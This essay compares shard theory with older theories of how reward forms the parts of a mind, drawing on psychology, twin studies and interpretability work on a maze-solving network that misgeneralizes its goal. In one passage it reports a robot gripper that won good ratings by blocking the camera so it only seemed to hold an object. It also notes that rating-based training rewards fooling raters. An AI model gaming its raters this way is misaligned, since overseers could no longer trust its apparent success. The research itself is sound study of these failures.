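Minsky also thought that children learn different things from different kinds of reward. If a child gets what she was trying for, she learns a better method of getting it. If her mother praises or shames her, she may learn a new goal. In shard theory, by contrast, sugar and a mother's smile both strengthen whatever was active beforehand, and new goals form through the same process as new methods.

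Minsky came closer than anyone else to anticipating Turner's picture of intelligence built from interlocking heuristics, but he didn't believe that reinforcement forms all the parts. In 1961 he wrote that he wasn't convinced that gradual learning of this kind should be central to models of intelligence, because an intelligent learner should often be able to learn something definite from a single experience. By 1986 his theory included agents with many different origins.

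John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took the economic side of the problem further in the 1980s. His programs consist of if-then rules, each with a number called its strength. Rules that fit the situation bid for the chance to act, and stronger rules bid more. The winning rule transfers the amount it bid from its own strength to the rule that acted before it and gave it the chance to bid. Reward from outside goes to whichever rule is acting when it arrives. Holland called the method the bucket brigade, after a line of people who pass buckets to a fire, because credit passes from each rule to the one before it.

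For example, the translator's trips to the kitchen could follow three rules: at the desk, walk to the kitchen; in the kitchen, open the tin; with the tin open, take a biscuit. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength, and a biscuit is worth 50. On the first trip, the tin rule passes 10 to the kitchen rule and receives 50 for the biscuit, so it ends with 140. The kitchen rule passes 10 to the desk rule and receives 10 from the tin rule, so it stays at 100. The desk rule also stays at 100, because the 10 it receives replaces its own bid, which leaves the system.

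| | Desk rule | Kitchen rule | Tin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one biscuit | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After two | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After three | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| In the long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The rule for leaving the desk gains no strength until the third trip, but it eventually becomes as strong as the rule for taking a biscuit from the tin. If a colleague then starts emptying the tin, the rules weaken in the order they strengthened. The tin rule drops to 450 on the first wasted trip, the kitchen rule starts to weaken on the second, and the desk rule on the third. Someone who worked this way would keep getting up from her desk after she had begun to lose interest in the tin.

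Holland's method also works over long delays, which are a problem for any learning rule that strengthens only what happened in the last few seconds. The payment that the kitchen rule receives works as a learned reward. But no rule in the chain represents biscuits as something to get. The closest the system comes to having an aim is that the three rules together lead to biscuits, as an observer can see.

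Eric Baum, another computer scientist, thought that Holland's accounting was too loose, because a rule could grow rich without doing anything useful. In the 1990s he designed a stricter economy, in which simple agents bid for sole control of the world. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that follows, and sells to the next bidder. An agent therefore profits only if its reward and sale price add up to more than it paid. The program deletes agents that go broke and creates new ones by altering copies of rich ones. Baum tested it on stacking coloured blocks in a given order. Given simple features and rewards for partial progress, the program learned to solve these problems with any number of blocks.

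Reward shapes the parts even more drastically in Baum's system than in shard theory, because it determines which parts exist. Baum's agents also illustrate Turner's point about reward as a cause. They survive by making money, but an agent may consist of only a fixed action and a fixed bid, with no representation of money.

### Interests and the reward they live on

The psychiatrist George Ainslie applied the idea of an internal market to people, most fully in a book of 1992. He called the parts interests. An interest consists of whatever behaviour a particular reward has selected, including the thoughts and precautions that help to obtain it, and it survives only if it obtains that reward at least some of the time. Interests compete because people discount the future in an unusual way. Ainslie argued from experiments with pigeons and people that a reward of size A after a delay D has a present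 value of roughly

A / (1 + kD)

where k is a constant that measures impatience. The value drops quickly over the first short delay and much more slowly after that.

Suppose a man likes to watch television late at night but also likes to feel rested. Watching from ten o'clock is worth 40 to him, and feeling rested at six the next morning is worth 100. Delay is measured in hours, and k is 1. At noon, the television is ten hours away and worth 40/11, or 3.6, while the rest is eighteen hours away and worth 100/19, or 5.3, so he intends to go to bed early. At ten o'clock, the television is worth 40 and the rest only 100/9, or 11, so he sits down to watch. Economists' usual formula, in which value falls by the same proportion every hour, would never produce this change of mind.

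On Ainslie's theory he has two interests, which control his behaviour at different times. The interest in sleep can act against the other only in advance, perhaps by getting him to lend the remote control to a neighbour. Ainslie used such manoeuvres to decide what to count as an interest. A taste for chocolate ice cream and a taste for vanilla aren't two interests, because neither would gain by restricting the other in advance. This test may be open to dispute, but Chan's complaint was that shard theory doesn't have one.

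Ainslie and the shard theorists also make different predictions about Udell's drinker, who avoids the bar for weeks and then has a binge. On Ainslie's account, he gives way because he could have a drink soon, while on Udell's, he gives way because something reminded him of drinking. These usually occur together, since a man standing outside a bar is near a drink and surrounded by reminders of it. An experimenter could separate them by showing him the reminders when he would have to wait hours for a drink, or by making a drink available at once with nothing to remind him of it. If delay is all that matters, only the second arrangement should tempt him much.

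Interests also differ from shards in their goals. Ainslie thought that all interests compete for reward, measured on a single internal scale that makes television comparable with sleep. Turner holds that reward forms a motive but is usually not the motive's goal.

Sotala's essays of 2019 are the closest precedent in time, and in some ways in content. In one example, a person's anger keeps getting them into trouble. Any learned rule that happens to block the anger is then rewarded, including one that makes the person confused whenever the anger starts. After a while the person seems to have a part that wants to prevent the anger and does so through confusion. Reinforcement selected a response that worked, and the result looks purposeful although nothing in the person planned it. Pope and Turner could use the example unchanged. But Sotala was collecting several models of how parts behave, and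 he didn't argue that reinforcement accounts for all of them.

### What the older theories leave over

| Theory | What the parts are | What forms them | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollard and Miller, 1950 | Habits, and learned drives such as fear | Relief from hunger, fear or another drive | Relief from the drive |
| Skinner, 1953 | Systems of responses | Reinforcement on the same occasions or of the same kind | Nothing; past consequences explain them |
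| Minsky, 1954 and 1961 | Connections or decisions in a machine | Reward soon after they were active | Nothing of their own |
| Minsky, 1986 | Simple agents with superiors and rivals | Reward, praise and blame, the genes, constrained development | Mostly their superiors' goals |
| Holland, 1980s | If-then rules | Random variation, then payment from later rules | Nothing; strength depends on payment |
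| Baum, 1990s | Simple agents with money | Random variation, then profit | Nothing; survival depends on profit |
| Ainslie, 1992 | Interests | The reward each one obtains | That reward |
| Sotala, 2019 | Subagents, some of which plan | Reinforcement, at least for the habitual ones | A goal, or just the habit |
| Pope and Turner, 2022 | Shards | Credit assignment in one learning network | Things as the learner understands them |

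Judging by the third column, Kulveit is largely right. The claim that reward forms the parts of a mind goes back at least to the middle of the twentieth century, and some of its earlier defenders worked it out in more detail. It still adds to pluralist models such as Wentworth's committee, in which the parts have no history. Pope and Turner might have added to Skinner and Holland's work a claim about where the parts are, a claim about what they want, or a use for the theory in training AI.

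Holland and Baum wrote programs that came already divided into rules or agents, and reward only selected among them. Skinner declined to study what happens inside the learner. A shard, by contrast, has to form within a single network whose connections can all serve any purpose at first. Older theories contain something similar. In *The Society of Mind*, a memory of solving a problem is a connection to all the agents that were active at the time, and the same agent can belong to many such memories. In 1991 Robert Jacobs and colleagues trained several small networks side by side and applied most of each correction to whichever network had done best on that example, so the networks came to specialise. But the researchers still chose the number of networks in advance.

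Millidge reads shard theory as a prediction that reward will divide a network without any such help. Reward should produce loosely connected circuits, each of which promotes some behaviour that earned reward in the past and competes with the others to control what happens next. He describes two ways this could be false. The network might be one big circuit, in which every reward slightly adjusts everything. Or it might first classify its situation and then produce the one action that suits it, so that behaviours never compete. All three networks could behave alike from the outside. The prediction that separate circuits will form is new compared with Skinner, Holland and Baum, and researchers can check it by looking inside trained networks. The policy gradient rule doesn't guarantee separate circuits, as Mia's single sum with two weights showed.

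The claim about aims dates back at least to 1937, when the psychologist Gordon Allport described a former sailor who longs for the sea. The man first went to sea to earn a living, but now he has money and no need to sail, and he wants the sea for itself. Allport thought that adult motives generally persist after the rewards that started them are gone. Edward Tolman, a behaviourist who believed in inner representations, argued from experiments of 1930 that rats learn a maze without any reward and use the knowledge as soon as there is food to find. Allport's theory therefore already included motives aimed at things themselves rather than at reward, and Tolman's included a world model that can direct such motives.

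Critics complained that Allport never explained how a motive becomes independent of its original reward. Pope and Turner's explanation is that reward strengthens the computations that were active when it arrived, so if the sailor was thinking about the sea and not his pay, he comes to want the sea. By the same reasoning, a sailor who spent every voyage thinking about his wages should lose interest in sailing once he is rich. This is also why Leo, who predicted reward whenever he saw juice, came to respond to the prospect of reward. Skinner couldn't have distinguished the two sailors, because they had done the same work for the same pay and he refused to explain behaviour by what they had in mind. Allport could have described the difference between them but had no reason to expect it. This part of the formation claim therefore adds something to both theories, though not much compared with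 the large body of older theory.

Since Turing, people had applied reinforcement to machines mostly to make them competent. Later, they asked what goals a trained system would end up with. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network trained on one objective might come to pursue another, though they mostly had in mind a system with a single objective of its own. Pope and Turner combined that worry with the older idea that a mind has many parts, and treated humans as the best available evidence about how such training turns out.

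One reader of the original post objected that the theory made human upbringing sound like reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. A known weakness of this method is that it rewards systems for fooling their raters. Turner replied that if shard theory is true, processes of this kind are the only ones known to have produced values compatible with ours. Anyone who thinks the method is hopeless for AI would then have to explain why it worked on people. This argument is new relative to the older theories, but it is no stronger than its premise about people, which Turner shares with Skinner.

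The reader's example was a robot gripper that got good ratings by putting its hand in front of the camera, so it only seemed to be holding the object. Skinner could have predicted that it would do this again, but he had no reason to ask whether it now aims to hold things, to look as if it is holding them, or just to put its hand in a certain place. These aims would lead to very different behaviour if someone moved the camera.

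## What the account rules out about people, and how it fares

Leon Lang, who wrote one of the early summaries of shard theory, agreed with much of what Pope and Turner say about reward but had trouble with their concept of shards. By their definition, any agent that has learned something from policy gradient training has shards, however it behaves afterward, so Lang couldn't derive a falsifiable prediction from it. He thought that defining "shard" as a name for certain computations proves nothing about those computations.

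A reader of Pope and Turner's original post made a similar complaint by comparing their picture of a person with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that learned to play Go and that uses a neural network to score positions. The reader thought the two were much the same, except that a collection of shards replaces the single scoring network. But a scoring network already responds to context, as neural networks generally do. The reader couldn't see what the shards would help anyone predict beyond what they could predict from knowing that a neural network had been trained.

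Lang was less critical of the account as applied to people. The programmer of a policy gradient agent writes the rule that strengthens its computations, so the agent contains strengthened computations by design. Nobody wrote the rule by which a brain changes, so the claim that human motives come from reinforced computations could be false, and it should have testable consequences.

### Timid among the sunflowers

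Pope and Turner expected readers to suspect that shard theory could explain anything, so they invented a finding that it can't easily explain, which is that tall sunflowers make people timid. Hardly anyone would believe this, and shard theory gives a reason to doubt it. Reward would have to have followed timid behaviour near sunflowers, and that doesn't happen in ordinary childhoods. If the finding turned out to be true, it would count against the theory.

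The reply has some force against the older pluralists, because the composition claim allows them to add a timid part that responds to sunflowers. But an evolutionary psychologist would also reject the finding, since no ancestor gained anything by cowering in front of a flower. Someone who knows only that neural networks generalise by similarity would reject it too, because sunflowers don't look much like anything people fear. Since these rivals also expect the finding to be false, its falsity doesn't favour shard theory over them.

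The reply also depends on what defenders would do if the finding held up. Suppose laboratories in six countries confirmed it. A defender could then point out that a tall sunflower looms over a small child much as an adult does, with a big round face, and that small children often benefit from being meek when a big face looks down at them. That story is easy to invent, and with enough ingenuity anyone can supply a history of reward for any true finding about people, so the absence of an obvious history doesn't rule out very much.

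The sunflower reply works only if its defenders name the relevant history before they see the result. If the looming face explains the timidity, short sunflowers should have no effect, and people whose parents punished argument should cringe more than people whose parents enjoyed it. These predictions could easily fail, so committing to them in advance would test the story.

### Strangers, shocks and sweets

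Pope and Turner also list real facts about people that they think shard theory explains well. Many people who would ruin a good coat to pull a drowning child out of a pond give nothing to save a child on another continent. On the shard account, most of a person's rewards for helping came when someone in trouble was right in front of her. For example, she cheered up a crying playmate, or she shared her lunch and her father saw it and smiled. The shard those rewards formed is therefore more active when she can see who needs help.

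Any pluralist model whose parts respond to context can make much the same prediction, wherever the helpful part came from. A test that distinguishes shard theory from these models would have to vary the reward. Suppose two sisters pack identical parcels for earthquake survivors abroad. One receives warm letters of thanks, while the other receives only a printed notice that her parcels have arrived. Both have done the same things and know the same facts about the results. The formation claim predicts that the sister who received the letters should later give more to strangers she can't see. Without such a comparison, the drowning child case supports only the composition claim.

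Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s look more promising, because he varied the situation systematically. An experimenter told each participant to give another man, the "learner", stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory task. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many participants went all the way to 450 volts. His book of 1974 gives these rates for seven of the conditions, each with forty men:

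| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Participant can hear the learner's complaints | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant has to force the learner's hand onto the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives the orders by telephone | About 21% |
| Two fellow participants, both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant does another job | 92.5% |

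Pope and Turner can explain this pattern with two shards, one that defers to authority and one that avoids hurting people. Bringing the learner closer activates the shard against hurting him, and moving the experimenter out of the room makes the deferential shard less active. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) also fits this explanation. It combined 21 of the conditions, in which 43.6% of the 740 participants went to the end, and found eight factors that made a difference, including how directive and legitimate the experimenter seemed and how close and direct the participant's dealings with the learner were.

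Many other explanations also fit, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists several. People may dislike openly defying an authority because others will think badly of them. Participants may arrive expecting a memory test and not know how to react to a role they never expected. They may also continue because people tend to carry on with whatever they have started. There is also reason not to rely heavily on the famous 65% obedience rate. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychologists have presented their classic experiments, draws on a historical account in which Milgram carefully adjusted his procedure until it produced a lot of obedience. The paper criticizes the bleak story he told but accepts that the situations influenced what people did.

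Milgram varied the situation but did not control for his participants' upbringing. His rates therefore show that obedience depends on context, which all the theories discussed here allow, but they are weak evidence of how the obedient part formed. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, some participants assured him that they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. The obedient part apparently steered them more toward seeming to obey than toward carrying out the order. The formation claim predicts this behavior in people whom adults had rewarded for looking obedient, and it predicts that children whose parents always checked that they had obeyed would grow up to either obey or openly refuse. Nobody can test this on Milgram's participants without knowing which of them had parents who checked.

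Pope and Turner's example of avoiding temptation is a shopper who stays out of the supermarket's sweets aisle. If he had a single utility function and had decided against sweets, he could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. On the shard account, he keeps away for the same reason that Udell's drinker avoids the bar, and Ainslie's interests would produce the same detour. The formation claim might help predict who takes the detour. In the juice example, a shard has no special tendency to bring up a thought that never helped before, so a shopper who has never benefited from a detour wouldn't be expected to think of one. However, a shard that plans might come up with a detour the first time he needs it. Until someone specifies when shards become able to plan, the shopper's choice of route can't test the theory.

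GeneSmith, a pseudonymous supporter of the theory, discussed a more extreme temptation with the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Millions of people know that a wire into the brain's reward centres would give them enormous pleasure, GeneSmith pointed out, yet practically nobody wants one. He thought shard theory explained this better than its rivals did, since most people's values form in childhoods that offer few such temptations, and those values then lead them to refuse the wire. Miller replied that people already manipulate their own reward systems in thousands of ways, including video games and social media, and asked why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't. His question is reasonable, because a theory of how reward forms motives should be able to explain differences between people by differences in their rewards, and GeneSmith's argument explains only why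 most people resist.

The last of these cases is the reversal of preferences over time. Someone may prefer two sweets today to three tomorrow, yet prefer three sweets in 101 days to two in 100. Pope and Turner suggest that sweets she can have now strongly activate the shard that wants them, because they resemble the situations in which it formed. Ainslie's formula predicts the same reversal without referring to her past experience. The two accounts make different predictions about a pleasure she has only read about and that resembles nothing she has enjoyed. She should reverse her preference about this too if one discounting curve applies to everything she wants, but should hardly do so until she has tried it if reversals come from shards.

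### Pigeons that kept pecking

Experimenters can control a pigeon's history of reward, which they can seldom do with a person's. Pope and Turner acknowledge a pigeon experiment that doesn't fit their theory. It concerns the sunk cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of the effort already spent on it. A shard theorist would suppose that people and animals persist because persistence has been rewarded in the past.

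The psychologists Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino published the experiment in 2005. Their pigeons pecked a key for food without knowing how many pecks they would need. On half the trials, food came after 10 pecks, on a quarter after 40, on an eighth after 80 and on an eighth after 160. A pigeon could also peck a second key to give up and start a new trial. If 10 pecks have brought no food, the expected number still to go is

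(0.5 × 30) + (0.25 × 70) + (0.25 × 150) = 70

A pigeon that always gives up after 10 pecks gets food on half its attempts, so it needs only about 20 pecks per meal, not counting pecks on the second key. Many pigeons nevertheless kept going when nothing signalled that the short run was over. In the last experiment of the series, Navarro and Fantino expected a particular history of reinforcement to encourage persistence through the long runs, but pigeons given that history persisted less than pigeons without it.

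This is the right kind of test, because the experimenters chose the pigeons' reinforcement history and predicted its effect before they saw the result. A defender could say that the history must have taught the pigeons something else, such as how to recognise a long run. That may be true, but it is an explanation fitted to the result afterwards, like the story about the looming sunflower.

Other pigeon experiments fit the formation claim better, so the results are mixed. In one, pigeons chose between an option that took more work and one that took less, sometimes after they had already put work into the harder one. They showed the sunk cost effect only if they had previously received food after putting work into the harder option. In another, pigeons tended to finish a run of 30 pecks that they had begun, even when switching would have taken fewer pecks, and the tendency depended on how much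 they had already done. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that only adult humans truly show the effect, because they apply a cultural rule against waste too widely. The pigeon results make that hard to maintain, but a rule learned from other people could still explain a good deal of human persistence, and people needn't be rewarded for persisting to learn it.

### Why genes might not reach a learned idea

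Everyone agrees that the parts discussed so far could be learned. The sharpest conflict is over whether evolution also supplies some parts ready-made, and Turner argues that it mostly can't. He starts with engineers who want an AI to value trees. Once trained, the AI will have some concept of a tree, but nobody can tell before training which of its circuits will hold that concept, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads the concept from them.

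Turner argues that genes are in the same position with respect to the brain if the cortex starts out largely random. A person's idea of death will involve different neurons from her neighbour's, and small children don't have the idea at all, so no gene can specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Genes also can't specify circuits that detect thoughts of cheating on a partner, seeking power or spending more on a failing project. They can specify a circuit attached to the eyes, because they determine where the nerve cells leaving the retina are. Turner readily accepts an inborn detector of cute faces that produces a little reward.

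Turner considered the objection that learned ideas might always end up in roughly the same part of the cortex. But people who are blind from birth use the areas of the cortex very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of thoughts about people would miss theirs. Since they still care about others, Turner concluded that no such circuit explains why anyone cares about others.

Another critic proposed a way around the problem. The genes could encode something like a few compressed pictures of trees, and a mechanism in the finished brain could search for the neuron that responded most strongly to them. He didn't think evolution had used actual pictures, but he argued that a few examples can pick out a concept without any knowledge of where the brain stores it. This seems right, so the argument shows that inborn values would be hard to encode, not impossible.

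Turner has treated it that way, at least in his estimates. He first put the chance that the genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 4%. He raised it to 8% after talking to Ngo, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old argument about chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called their pecking innate, but a later critic pointed out that it develops from movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30%. Researchers had found a training method, gradient routing, that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen region, and he thought genes might direct learning in a similar way. Since one discovery in machine learning raised his estimate tenfold, the argument seems to have depended on which designs people had so far imagined.

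### What Miller's twins show

Miller made the best-known case against the theory's view of human nature in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He called it a relatively "Blank Slate" account, meaning one in which the mind starts out almost empty and learns nearly everything from experience. He objected that genes can build a heart or inner ear without first finding a finished one, so Turner's argument, if it worked, would also rule out the evolution of complicated organs. Pope replied that the difficulty is specific to learned concepts, because an inborn circuit has to connect with something the genes didn't lay out, much as a cell's machinery has to obey the laws of chemistry. On this view, the difficulty limits how genes can shape values but gives no reason to doubt that they do.

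Miller's main evidence came from behaviour genetics. The heritability of a trait is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences, from 0 to 1. A 2015 meta-analysis covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller cited figures of about 0.4 for political values and for the main personality traits. Religiosity, vegetarianism, preferences about partners and attitudes to dishonesty are also heritable. The household people grew up in usually explained much less than one might expect.

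The usual method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Suppose identical twins' scores on a conservatism questionnaire have a correlation of 0.60 and fraternal twins' scores have one of 0.40. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference:

2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40

Subtracting the genetic estimate from the identical twins' correlation gives the estimate for the shared household, 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The correlations are invented. We can tell from the calculation that genes matter, but not how.

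Genes might influence desires entirely through reward. Suppose genes determine whether sugar gives a baby a reward of 1 or 0.2. Under the learning rule that Mia followed, a baby with the weaker reward ends up less keen on juice after the same number of grabs. Identical twins would always have the same sensitivity to sugar, while fraternal twins would sometimes differ. A twin study would therefore find that the desire for juice is heritable, even though no baby started with a part that steered toward juice.

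Turner and Pope both answered Miller in this way. Turner had already given the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though nobody thinks evolution installed algebra. The genes presumably affect how well the relevant brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect. Pope added that breeders couldn't have produced tame foxes unless the foxes' inborn reward circuits varied. His rough guess had always been that genes explain about half of the variation in a trait, including values. He said shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular figure, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

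The reply defends the theory against Miller's figures, but if the theory is equally compatible with a heritability of 0.2 and one of 0.7, then no ordinary twin study can support it either. The figures are also less certain than they look. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, points out that twin models count interactions between genes and the shared household as heritability. Shard theorists should expect such interactions, because a baby's sensitivity to sugar makes no difference to her desire for juice if her parents never buy any.

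Miller thought he had a stronger argument in how heritability changes with age. He reasoned that if genes set up a simple reward system before birth and experience does the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up, but it often rises. For intelligence, he cited a rise from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Byrnes found this unsurprising. He imagined a girl whose inborn reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who isn't authoritarian as a child because she never hears any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and eventually comes across the ideas that suit her. Pope made the same point about trained agents, which act at random at first and increasingly reflect their reward function as training continues.

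I think this answer is persuasive, since the same reward circuits keep working throughout life and have more and more to work on. But nativists, who believe that many motives are inborn, can explain the rise just as easily. Sexual jealousy and parental feeling may be inborn and still appear only at the relevant age.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Byrnes complained that Pope and Turner say "values" where he would say "desires". He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and there is obviously no gene for each one. Miller's questionnaires measure broad tendencies such as conservatism, which could be heritable even if people learn every particular desire. The word "random" also caused confusion. Miller cited brain scans showing that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, but Pope and Turner had claimed only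 that its fine local connections start out random, so they could accept that genes determine which regions connect to which.

A disagreement about method remains. Miller would begin by asking what problem a behaviour helped our ancestors to solve. He cited the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued that genes can leave out any information the environment reliably provides. Lungs grow properly only in air, but nobody says they learn their structure from the atmosphere. By the same reasoning, jealousy could depend on experience at every stage and still be an adaptation. Miller worried that once people call something learned, they stop asking what it is for. Turner granted that if the cortex turned out not to start from scratch, he would suspect other influences on how people get their values and would put less weight on the mechanism he and Pope had proposed.

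### Inborn drives that learn their targets

Byrnes's model lies between these positions. He agrees that the brain learns its concepts from scratch, but he doesn't think the inborn part is crude. He guesses that describing the reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. He also expects the circuitry to change with age, for example at puberty, through development rather than learning.

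Byrnes proposes a way for an inborn circuit to respond to learned ideas without having to locate them in the brain. Suppose a circuit in the brainstem receives a signal whenever a child tastes something rotten, and produces a grimace and a feeling of disgust. Another area learns to predict that signal from other brain activity. After some bad experiences, it responds to the smell of a bin, the sight of mould and eventually the word "maggots". The brainstem still receives one signal from the same place, but the signal now depends on what the child has learned. In his comments on LawrenceC, Byrnes added that the brainstem also has direct access to tastes and smells, so some things disgust people without any learning.

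He was less sure about deference to authority. A child could learn not to annoy Elodie, who hits people, through ordinary reinforcement alone. But he suspects that some simple inborn reactions contribute to the human tendency to form hierarchies, though he admits he doesn't know what they are. If people have inborn reactions to someone who acts like a superior, the obedience in Milgram's results isn't purely a product of who rewarded them for what.

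Pope cited Byrnes's predictors approvingly in his reply to Miller, so he evidently doesn't see them as a threat. But they weaken the formation claim, because if an inborn drive can acquire a learned target through prediction, credit assignment doesn't have to create every part or fix everything a part steers toward.

### Changes of mind without a reward

The 2024 review *Shard Theory* asks whether the theory is true of humans. Its pseudonymous writer finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, the kind of learning in which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the footsteps of the assistant who fed them. But people also have declarative memory, the memory for facts and events they can put into words. The review objects that shard theory leaves out top-down influences, in which what a person already knows or intends affects what she learns. Such influences could make the learning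 of values less local than the theory suggests.

For example, a man has spent two years telling jokes to a colleague who always laughs. Then a friend tells him that she has been flattering him because she wants a loan, and he stops. Her laughter should have given him a strong shard for her company, and nothing except the friend's remark has happened to weaken it. A defender can answer that the shard acts through his world model, which no longer represents her as someone who likes him. This is plausible, but it gives his beliefs much of the control over what he wants, and the theory has no rule for how a new belief changes an old shard.

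Another commenter, who accepts much of shard theory, thinks people learn most of their values through language. Societies work out ideas such as loyalty and fairness over generations because large groups need them, and children absorb these ideas from what they hear and read. Inborn drives help make these ideas matter to the child, but the child needn't be rewarded separately for each value. If so, two children with similar rewards who grew up on different stories should have noticeably different values. Under the formation claim, the differences should be much smaller, unless the stories themselves were rewarding in different ways.

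### Wanting something before it has paid

An experiment could distinguish these accounts by teaching an animal what a cue predicts and then activating a drive that has never been active. According to the formation claim, the animal has no reason to pursue the cue until pursuing it has brought reward. On Byrnes's account, the animal may pursue the cue at once, because the inborn drive can use what the animal has learned by prediction.

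Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment much like this in 2013. Whenever a certain lever appeared, their rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated it and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state and all their experience with the lever had been unpleasant.

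It is hard to see how credit assignment could have produced that attraction, since the rats had never had a rewarding encounter with the lever. No gene could have specified the lever either. A defender could still count the salt craving itself as one of the few inborn reactions that the theory allows, and salt hunger is far simpler than honesty or friendship. But the strict form of the formation claim, that past reinforcement creates every motive directed at a learned object, looks false for rats. The result doesn't count against a weaker form, that reinforcement builds most of the motives that inborn drives don't supply.

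Miller's position would need evidence of a motive that Byrnes's predictors can't explain. The motive would have to concern an idea with no characteristic sight, taste or feeling for a predictor to learn from, and appear in people whose experiences of that idea had almost nothing in common. Jealousy might qualify if people felt it the first time they read about a partner's affair in a letter, whether they were blind or sighted, and whether or not they had ever had a rival for anyone's attention. A shard theorist would expect the strength of the jealousy to depend on earlier rewards and losses in competing for affection. Those experiences would be difficult to measure before the letter arrives, but without such measurements either side could explain the jealousy afterwards.

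## Whether reinforcement produces separable goals in small trained agents

If reinforcement tends to build minds out of parts, those parts should be easiest to find in small artificial networks. Unlike a rat, such a network has no inborn drives. Its trainers choose every reward it gets, and researchers can record or alter any signal inside it, whereas nobody can read a rat's brain in detail.

Deliberately damaging a network could help tell Millidge's three possibilities apart. For example, a network might steer a mouse through mazes containing cheese and water. If it has a separate circuit for each behaviour, disabling the cheese circuit would leave a mouse that still goes for water. If only the circuits that interpret the scene are separate, disabling the one that registers cheese would stop the mouse from detecting cheese without removing any motive. If the network is one tangled circuit,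 damage anywhere would make the mouse a little worse at everything.

When Millidge set out these possibilities in early 2023, hardly anyone had looked inside a sizeable network trained by policy gradients, and the evidence from other kinds of network was mixed. In one well-studied image classifier, detectors for curves feed detectors for fur, which feed detectors for dogs, and each later detector draws on so many earlier ones that parts are hard to isolate. Language models seemed to contain circuits that were more independent of one another.

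Udell predicts in *Shard Theory* that simple learners pick up many proxies for reward, as long as each proxy brings the learner some additional reward. This condition matters a good deal for the results below.

### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The fullest test so far uses a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its trainers intended. The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze. Its input is a small image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier moves. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward available.

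During training, the cheese always lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million moves, until the mouse got the cheese almost every time. Then the researchers put the cheese elsewhere. In some mazes the mouse went to it, and in others it walked past and headed for the top right.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, set out to explain the difference in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They ran the network in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork and the cheese lay outside the region where it had been placed in training. In these mazes the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it got the cheese in 71.4% of them.

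The mouse was more likely to take the cheese if the cheese was fewer steps from the fork, closer to the fork in a straight line, or closer to the top-right corner. A statistical model using these three distances predicted the mouse's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

The straight-line distance is the most interesting of the three. Two squares on either side of a wall can be fifteen steps apart, and a mouse that wanted cheese as soon as possible would care only about the steps. If cheese that merely looks close attracts the mouse more, then visual closeness is triggering the behaviour, much as the sight of a juice pouch triggers the baby's reach. But the evidence for this effect is thin. Leaving the straight-line distance out of the model lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it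 out sometimes made no difference. Leaving out the cheese's distance from the corner mattered much more, lowering accuracy to 75.9%.

The team also considered a single utility function that might produce much of this behaviour. The mouse would gain a little utility on every move from being near the corner and a fixed amount from the cheese. It would discount later gains and would not know that eating the cheese ends the episode. The team doubted that such a function would match the data in detail, but they didn't check.

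### What the researchers found inside

The network's activity about halfway through consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out roughly like a map of the maze. The team looked at these channels while moving the cheese and found eleven in which a patch of high values followed it.

To test whether these channels influence the mouse, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently pass on the position of the cheese, along with something else that has a weaker effect.

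The team could also redirect the mouse by setting one number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, to a high value. This often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. The edit worked best near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Turner estimated offhand that edits to about eleven numbers would bring the mouse to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

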